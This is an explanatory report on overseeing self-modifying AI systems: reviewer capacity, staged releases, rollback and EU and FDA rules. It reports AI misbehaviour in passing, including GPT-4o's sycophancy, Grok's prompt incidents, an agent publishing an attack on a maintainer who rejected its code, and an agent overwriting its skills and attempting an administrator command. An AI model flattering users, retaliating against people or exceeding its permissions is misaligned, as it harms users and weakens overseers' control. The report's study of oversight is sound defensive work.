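The last change concerns a fixed part, so the system can't propose it. If an automatic rule or a second model approves a change, the person who chose that approver is still responsible for the result. A second model is also a weak safeguard for changes that affect payments, because model reviewers approved insecure changes in Roesner and Kohno's experiments.

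A second reviewer helps only if the two judge separately. If each catches 60% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If one follows the other, they still catch 60% but use twice the staff time. The shop could choose one reviewer from refunds and one from security, and ask each to write down a decision before seeing the other's.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who chooses how to approve his coding agent's actions based on their consequences. He lets an automatic classifier approve the commands the agent runs for his own work. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review himself.

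### An experiment with a simulated supervisor

Supervision can also happen while a system is learning, before there is a finished candidate to approve. Roesner and Kohno see a possible role for people here and cite an experiment in which limited supervision reduced the loss of safety. A language model played the supervisor in that experiment, so they insert the words "simulated human" when they quote its claim.

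In *Towards Healthy Evolution*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B as that supervisor. They added it to Absolute-Zero, the self-training method that Shao and colleagues had also tested, and to R-Zero, a similar method. The supervisor commented on the tasks, plans, reasoning and answers, and on how many answers passed. A model then merged a summary of these comments into the system prompt for the next step. The supervisor could point out errors and risks but couldn't supply answers, and it didn't approve or reject new versions of the model.

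The table compares each starting model with the same model after self-training alone and after self-training with the supervisor. All figures are percentages. Lower is better for successful attacks, and higher is better for resistance to reward hacking, which here means avoiding shortcuts that earned high ratings in the past.

| Model | Attacks: start | Alone | Supervised | Resistance: start | Alone | Supervised |
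|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero, Coder-3B | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Absolute-Zero, 7B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |
| Absolute-Zero, Coder-7B | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 |
| Absolute-Zero, Coder-14B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

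Attacks succeeded less often against all six models when they were trained with the supervisor than without it, and average coding and mathematics scores differed by no more than two points. But training without the supervisor had made only the three Coder models more vulnerable to attack. The supervisor reversed about a fifth of that increase in the smallest Coder model and nearly all of it in the largest, and it left Coder-7B less vulnerable than before training.

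Resistance fell in five models without the supervisor, and all five recovered at least part of the loss with it. The test cases are adapted from Shao and colleagues' work on misleading memories. There are only 41 of them, so the largest gain, in R-Zero's 8B model, amounts to 16 more cases handled well.

The word "limited" could also mislead, because the supervisor reviewed every step to produce the figures in the table. In a separate test on two models, reviewing 30% to 40% of the material brought nearly the full benefit. That test averaged coding, mathematics and safety scores, so it doesn't show how much safety partial review would preserve.

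Shi and colleagues removed one kind of comment at a time. Removing the comments on pass rates lowered the average score the most, by 14.3%, compared with 1.7% to 6.2% for the other kinds. A short program could calculate those pass rates, so the most useful feedback may not have depended much on humanlike judgement.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the model they chose as supervisor. It was larger than any model it supervised and, unlike a person, didn't get tired. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that one model's comments can make another safer, but not that people could do the same.

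### How carefully people review

The evidence on real reviewers comes mostly from ordinary software development, where people also approve changes that AI has written. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

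| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with human comments still rose by about two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39 ≈ 1.7). But the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures measure only visible scrutiny, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

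The volume of pull requests seems to explain the decline in human review better than blind trust in AI does. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were no less likely to review the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer over them.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which gives some support to the view that the company lost little by reviewing less. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal and that the company is a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and much new code.

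The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Many changes may therefore get no explicit review while the rest get a thorough one.

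*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

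Approval rates for agents' permission requests are more worrying. Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were dangerous.

A better measure is the share of dangerous commands that people block. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

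Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, so an independent test would be valuable. Approving a command is also quicker and more repetitive than studying an approval record. The result is strong evidence against asking people to make hundreds of small decisions, but weaker evidence about a person who makes three careful ones a day.

### Counting the hours

The shop can estimate its review load before it starts. Assume that the proposer writes 200 candidates a day, 5% pass the tests and a person needs 30 minutes to review each one:

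200 × 0.05 × 0.5 hours = 5 hours a day

One person could do this but would have time for little else. If the proposer tripled its output, the work would take 15 hours, and a reviewer with five hours could spend only ten minutes on each candidate.

A pass rate of 5% should also make the shop suspicious, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of worthless candidates would produce about the same rate if every candidate were worthless. The reviewer could then spend all five hours on changes that improve nothing. If all ten passing candidates are worthless, retesting them on new requests at the same error rate would leave an average of half a candidate, or 15 minutes of review. The retest would also reject some real improvements, but the reviewer's time would go to candidates with better evidence.

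The shop can also review the most promising of the ten candidates first and leave the rest. The tests compared each candidate with the same incumbent, so after the shop releases one, it has to test the others again against the new version.

Some existing systems produce far fewer changes than this example. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, which would take three and a half hours in total to review. Hope made about six changes a day to its own code, which would take about three hours a day to review.

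### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics of human approval expect it to become a formality as AI systems produce more changes. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. Reviewers also have an incentive to approve quickly, because a delay is visible at once, while the harm from a careless approval may appear months later or never. Approval without a careful review can be worse than none if the team relies on it and relaxes its other checks.

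One option is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, so the difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But if a candidate combines five edits, one harmful edit can pass because the other four raise the score. The shop should combine only related edits and test them together.

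In review by exception, people see only the changes that need them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. A fault the AI can't recognise may then never reach a person. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The shop could send a person every change that affects payments, permissions or memory, along with any suspiciously large gain, as the Infinity Machine's kernel does.

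Random audits can then check the changes that no person reviewed. If five of a month's 50 automatic approvals are bad, a random sample of five has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. Over four months at the same rate, the chance rises to 89%. Audits find faults only after release, so they suit changes that the shop can undo easily.

The shop can test its approvers by adding candidates with planted faults to the queue and making sure that these can't go live even if someone approves them. If the approvers catch 15 of 20, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. Cao suggests judging oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is, and the shop can use planted faults to measure that too. The planted faults have to be as subtle as real ones, or the results will make the approvers look better than they are. Reviewing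 20 of these candidates takes ten hours.

A poor result should lead the team to change how it works. If approvers catch only 5% of the planted faults, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, adding a second, equally tired approver would raise the rate to about 10% at best. Cutting the number of reviews would probably help more.

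## Releasing a change and undoing it

An approved change can still fail, because customers may send requests that the tests didn't cover and the approver didn't consider. The shop can limit the damage by releasing the change in stages and keeping the old version ready. Suppose the proposer has revised the rejected carrier-record change so that the deciding node treats the carrier's record as one piece of evidence among several. The head of refunds has approved the result as version 43, which will replace version 41.

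### From shadow run to full release

The release starts with a shadow run, in which version 43 gets a copy of each new request while version 41 continues to answer customers. Version 43's refunds go to the stand-in payment service, its replies go to a log, and its notes go to a separate copy of the memory file. Staff then examine the requests that the two versions handled differently.

A shadow run uses live requests, so it can expose a candidate that behaves well only when an order number begins with "TEST". But customers never see version 43's replies, so the run can't show how they would react. Comparing the versions also misses any mistake that both make, and running both roughly doubles the model costs.

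Next, the shop lets version 43 serve perhaps 5% of customers. It should choose them at random and keep each customer on the same version, because otherwise staff can't tell which version led to a complaint. If nothing goes wrong, the shop raises the share to 25% and then to 100%. It keeps version 41 installed throughout.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn releases changes to its customer support agent. An optimiser rewrites the agent's prompts about once a week. Each candidate must pass regression checks before a staged release, and the agent can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails. LinkedIn tries new methods on new, low-traffic services before extending them to busy ones.

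LinkedIn also ran a two-week test with half the users on the old agent and half on the new one. The share of questions users resolved through self-service rose by 9.0 percentage points, and routing accuracy rose by 30.6 points. The new agent differed in its prompt, its document search and its improvement loop, so the test can't show which of these helped. It also doesn't show how much harm the staged releases prevented.

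### What a small release can detect

If a fault harms one session in 1,000, a release of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of missing it. As in the sandbox, the shop needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of catching it. At 400 requests a day, that takes 150 days if the new version handles 5% of them. A shadow run takes only about a week, because it covers every request, and it harms nobody. It is therefore better for finding rare wrong decisions, as long as staff can recognise them without seeing the customer's response.

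These figures assume that someone notices every harm. If staff notice only half, the shop needs about 6,000 sessions.

A fault that makes an existing problem more common is harder to find. Suppose 1% of version 41's sessions end in a complaint, and version 43 raises that to 1.5%. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 7,700 sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 sessions a day, that would take more than a year.

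A small release helps most with common faults that staff take time to notice. If a fault harms one customer in 20 and staff need three days to react, a full release harms about 60 people in that time, while a 5% release harms about three. For the fault that harms one session in 1,000, the shop should expect about three harms in 3,000 sessions, however quickly it collects them.

### Three releases that went wrong

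Three well-documented failures show what tests and early releases can miss. In each case, people made the change rather than an AI system changing itself.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran offline evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and a small user trial before the release. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

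A larger trial would probably have had the same result, since the trial measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company later promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to let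 some volunteers try certain updates early.

The second failure involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt Grok used on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In that statement, xAI does not mention any tests of the change or give an end time, so the exact duration is unclear.

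xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor its answers around the clock. It had already blamed an unapproved prompt change for an incident that February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports. In July Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The measures announced in May evidently didn't prevent that incident. A rule against unreviewed changes can't stop a harmful one that reviewers approve.

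Anthropic's case is closer to the small edits that a self-modifying system makes. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

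Two other changes made the complaints harder to explain. On March 4 Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on April 7. On March 26 it had released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

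Anthropic now says it will run broad evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promises gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more people. The shop could avoid some of Anthropic's confusion by releasing one change at a time, but this would slow down a system that produces several good changes a week.

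### Saving the whole system as one version

To return to version 41, the shop has to know everything that was in it. A saved copy of the deciding prompt isn't enough, because the same prompt can behave differently with another model, tool or memory file. Each release should therefore have one number that covers the prompts, the graph, the tools, the memory and the exact model version.

Undoing a change to an agent may require restoring several files. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, loads several text files into the model's context on every turn, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md the agent's personality and limits, and MEMORY.md its long-term memories, while other files describe the agent and its user. Restoring only SOUL.md would bring back the agent's earlier personality and limits but keep any memories added since.

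The shop doesn't control some parts. A model provider may withdraw the model that version 41 used, and a carrier may change the service behind a tool. The shop should record the versions of these parts too, and test version 41 again when one of them changes. Otherwise the shop may discover during an emergency that its old version no longer works.

The record also needs to show which version each release came from. Suppose version 44 shortens the replies of version 43, and version 45 adds a saved plan for late parcels. If staff then find a fault in the carrier-record node, going back from 45 to 44 won't remove it, because version 43 introduced the node. The record shows that 41 is the last release without the node, so the shop can restore that version and reapply the shorter replies after testing the combination. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) similarly proposes making each lasting change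 a patch that records its origin, its scope and a way to undo it.

Memory is easy to leave out because the system constantly rewrites it. *EvoArena* (2026) points out that when an agent replaces an old rule with a newer one, it can lose the rule that a later rollback would need. The paper proposes a memory system that keeps a history of what changed, why, and on what evidence. The shop would keep the old 30-day refund rule on file after the policy moves to 14 days, so staff could restore it if the policy changes back.

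### Deciding when to roll back

The shop should choose its rollback signals before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. With invented thresholds, the list might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Payment above $100 without staff approval | One case | Stop payments and restore version 41 automatically |
| Private details sent to the wrong customer | One case | Stop replies and restore version 41 automatically |
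| Average refund | 20% above version 41's for three days | Stop expanding the release and have staff investigate |
| Complaints | Significantly more than for version 41 | Stop expanding the release and have staff investigate |

Comparing the two versions over the same days matters because a postal strike would raise refunds and complaints for both. Satisfaction scores aren't on the list because customers may be happiest with a version that pays too much. The scores can still prompt an investigation, but the GPT-4o update shows why good scores shouldn't outweigh other evidence.

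Releases would be almost impossible if too many signals triggered automatic rollback. If the shop checks ten independent signals a day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 30-day release has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. It therefore makes sense to reserve automatic rollback for serious events that should never happen, and to let people investigate the rest.

A full rollback can also be slow, so the shop needs a quick way to reduce harm in the meantime. OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm while it prepared to restore the old model. Wang and colleagues describe a corrupted search index at LinkedIn that would have taken hours to rebuild. Engineers cut the recovery time to minutes by redirecting queries to a set of documents they knew to be safe. The shop could send all refund decisions to staff until version 41 is running again.

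### Why rollback can fail

Restoring the old prompts may leave the fault in the system's memory. Suppose version 43 saves a note that one carrier's records are always reliable. If the restored version 41 reads the same memory file, it may refuse valid claims because of that note. Tallam's experiment gives some evidence of this, because restoring an agent's self-description only partly restored its behaviour.

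Tallam tried to confirm this in a later pilot in the same paper, using models from two companies. After the original description was restored, the answers still differed in meaning from the original ones by almost 80% as much, on average, as they had before. This adds little support, because the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the personality change, and the pilot had no condition in which the agent also lost its memories. As Tallam acknowledges, the answers may have differed simply because the prompt contained extra text.

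One remedy is to restore the memory too. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that saves a complete snapshot each time an agent writes a memory. A user can select an earlier snapshot by number or by describing it in ordinary language, and the agent then reads only that snapshot. In tests with long conversations, this helped agents answer as if the later messages had never arrived, and worked substantially better than methods based on prompts or retrieval alone.

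But a complete restoration also deletes useful memories. If the shop restores its memory from three weeks ago to remove the note about the carrier, it also loses a customer's new address from last Tuesday. Deleting only the bad note keeps the address but may miss other notes that version 43 based on it. LinkedIn avoids much of this problem by carrying no hidden memory from one session to the next. Its agent keeps lasting knowledge only in versioned files that have passed an evaluation, so it can't learn from a single conversation without that check.

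A fault can also survive in later versions. Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents kept their unsafe instructions through further rounds of clean tests. The shop therefore has to check every descendant of the faulty version, including candidates still waiting for approval. It should also look for parts copied from the faulty version into other branches.

A rollback can't recall a refund or an email that the system has already sent. Su and colleagues don't try to reverse effects on outside services, and they note that existing tools for rewinding an agent's session have the same limit. The shop can use its logs to find the affected customers, reopen wrongly refused claims and warn people whose details it exposed. During the early stages it could also hold each refund for a day before payment, which would make some mistakes reversible but make every honest customer wait longer.

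### Agents that edit their own instructions

As of October 2026, there was no well-sourced public case of a deployed agent harmed by its own edits to its instruction or personality file. The nearest case involves MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, an article attacking him appeared on the agent's blog.

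Shambaugh reprints the agent's SOUL.md file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and an invitation to update the file as the agent learned who it was. The anonymous operator claimed to have given little guidance and not to know when some of those lines appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment".

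Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction. That figure covers both the possibility that the operator wrote the combative lines and the possibility that the agent did. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His best guess is that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it, but there is no public log of the edits to confirm this.

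*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites Shambaugh's account as a reason to deny its own agents write access to SOUL.md. This precaution takes little effort, though the account doesn't establish that the agent's personality drifted. A complete edit history would help settle such questions. Keeping one is practical, since Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard*, which accompanies *Agents of Chaos*, charts every edit to the agents' text files across all sessions of a live study.

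A university lab has documented a different kind of self-edit much better. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that damaged its own list of skills. Cuadros, who ran the system, had forwarded it a social media thread about a software tool. Six hours earlier, a second agent had told it not to install that tool. When Cuadros wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking", the agent treated this as permission. It installed 107 new skills and overwrote its skill list, removing all 17 original entries. It then attempted an administrator command before Cuadros stopped it, about 12 minutes after the episode began.

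The first clean-up, about 18 hours after the incident, was incomplete. The second agent removed one software package that the first had installed for the whole computer, but it missed the new skills and the damaged list, which a fuller investigation found days later. Cuadros and Maiga rely mainly on system logs, but they describe a single incident in a system with few restrictions, and Cuadros both operated the system and helped investigate the incident. They recommend comparing the skill list and all the files with their earlier state after any such incident, which requires a copy saved beforehand.

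## What laws and standards require when an AI system changes

When a product changes after it goes on sale, regulators who checked it beforehand can treat it as a new product that needs a fresh check. They can also approve a range of future changes at the outset, together with the procedure for testing them, so that the maker can make those changes without applying again. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches, as does the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. The FDA has set out in detail what a plan for future changes should contain.

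Most of these rules cover only uses of AI that legislators consider dangerous, which include hiring but not shop refunds. A system that sorts job applications is therefore a better example than the refund system of how the rules work.

### When a changed system counts as new

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

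After release, a change may be a "substantial modification". Under the definition in Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

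The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. The definition doesn't mention who makes the change, so it can cover changes that a system makes to itself. It can also cover changes to parts other than the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series. All three have an interest in how broadly regulators read the definition, though CERRE states that they aren't responsible for the contents.

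Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and then varies the example:

| Change to the hiring system | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Also judges current employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment didn't anticipate it |
| Ranks applicants for every job in the company | Unclear, because the purpose widens within one listed use |
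| Retrains on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups |
| Changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data don't |
| Runs on a newer version of the underlying model | Depends on whether the first assessment covered such updates |

A self-improving system would mostly make changes that resemble the unclear cases, and Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes these harder to judge. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that compliance "is affected". A provider could therefore avoid a new assessment under the definition by testing a reworded prompt and showing that nothing relevant had changed, but almost any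 new prompt for a hiring decision would need one under the recital. The definition's narrower wording should probably prevail, because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles.

Providers of hiring systems and most other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses carry out the new assessment themselves, without an independent body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Schnurr writes that, under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a company can also skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. In a prompt graph, the company may not know which aspects those are, because deleting a link can make an unchanged prompt unsafe.

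The same problem arises between systems from different companies. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly based on the first system's risk scores. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarms may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

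### Changes planned at the first assessment

Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description could plausibly include a system that rewrites its own prompts, though neither the article nor the recital mentions prompts.

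Suppose the hiring system's provider documents a plan that lets the system reword its prompt for summarising CVs, as long as the error rate for every group of applicants stays within one percentage point of that group's rate in the assessed version. A rewording that meets this condition probably qualifies for the exception. Adding video analysis would fall outside the plan, even if the changed system scored well on the same test.

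A plan that allowed the system to "improve any prompt" would determine very little in advance. Schnurr notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have to choose between a broad first assessment, which takes more work at the start, and a narrow one, which leads to more reassessments later. The exception is hard to use for a system like a hyperagent, because its designers don't know what changes it will make. Its provider could instead specify the fixed parts, the invariants and the tests, but it's unclear whether that would satisfy the Act.

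Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations (feedback loops). *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a screening tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it advanced. If the tool wrongly rejects people with career breaks, they aren't hired, so the data never include evidence that they would have done well. Each new version then learns from data skewed by the last version's mistakes. The retailer could correct for this by interviewing a small random sample of the people the tool rejects.

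### Who is responsible after a change

If the retailer makes a substantial modification to the system it bought, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The same happens if a company turns a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking applicants.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the vendor to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The vendor does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

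Article 25 is written on the assumption that a company makes the change. If a vendor designs a hiring system to rewrite its own prompts using a retailer's data, and the retailer switches that process on, the article has no specific rule for deciding which of them made the modification. A signed approval record would at least show which company accepted the change.

Schnurr identifies a related gap. An agent with access to a company's information systems might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, but Article 25 is designed for deliberate decisions about how to use a system. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate linked actions as high-risk when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines would help classify such a system, but wouldn't by themselves determine who is responsible for it.

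A staged release may also fall under the Act, which exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests under safeguards that include a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. Schnurr points out that a trial of a new version within an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of the modified system. A retailer that sends 5% of applicants to a new version might therefore need the new assessment before the trial. A shadow run is probably easier to defend, because the new version's rankings don't affect anyone.

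### The postponed dates

None of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems applied yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the legislators chose fixed dates.

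The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a hiring system in 2026 and keep it outside the Act for years by avoiding significant design changes. If the system redesigned itself in 2028, it could lose the exemption, so the company has a reason to switch off self-improvement or keep every change small.

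### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many companies build on, separately from the systems that use them. Providers of these models have had to meet documentation and copyright requirements since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model. According to Schnurr, this happens under Commission guidelines from July 2025 when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working threshold described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) is a modification that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that is 10²⁵ operations.

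Most self-modification falls far below this figure. Changes to a scaffold involve no training. Fan and colleagues' weight edits needed none either, yet one of them left a model unable to answer anything correctly. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has examined comparing a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a change, which would detect such an edit. This takes more work than counting operations, and someone would still have to decide how large a difference makes a new model.

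### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

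The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether people or the software will carry them out.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and release it, including the results a change must achieve.
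- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Manufacturers must follow an authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. The protocol is in effect an acceptance rule that the manufacturer sets and the FDA reviews before any candidate exists.

A hypothetical program flags suspected bleeding in brain scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for one new make of scanner. The protocol requires a test on 300 new scans with confirmed bleeding. The lower end of the 95% interval for the detection rate must be at least 92%. The protocol also limits false alarms.

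The retrained program detects 288 of the 300 cases, or 96%, and the lower end of the interval is about 93%. If it also meets the limit on false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without going back to the FDA. If it had detected only 279 cases, or 93%, the lower end would have been about 90%. The manufacturer would then have to keep the old version for that scanner, even though the plan describes this kind of change.

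If the manufacturer finds that the program can also detect tumours, adding that function would fall outside the plan because it gives the device a new use. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application even if the test results were excellent. It also can't lower the 92% requirement to 88% after a disappointing test, because such a change to the plan generally needs the FDA's review.

FDA review is the strongest legal model for approving self-changes in advance because an outside authority examines the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a hiring system in the EU would assess its own. But the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which suits a program that retrains itself on new scans much better than an agent that may rewrite any part of its code. Approving a plan also makes safety depend more on the test protocol. If the protocol's 300 scans all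 come from one hospital, every version that passes may share a weakness that appears only at other hospitals.

### State laws on the largest developers

A few US state laws apply to AI self-improvement at the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

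These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It must cover risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 doesn't mention self-improvement, but a model that helps rewrite its own scaffold inside the company is in internal use. Laws that apply only at release would miss that work, which may go on for months before a customer sees any result.

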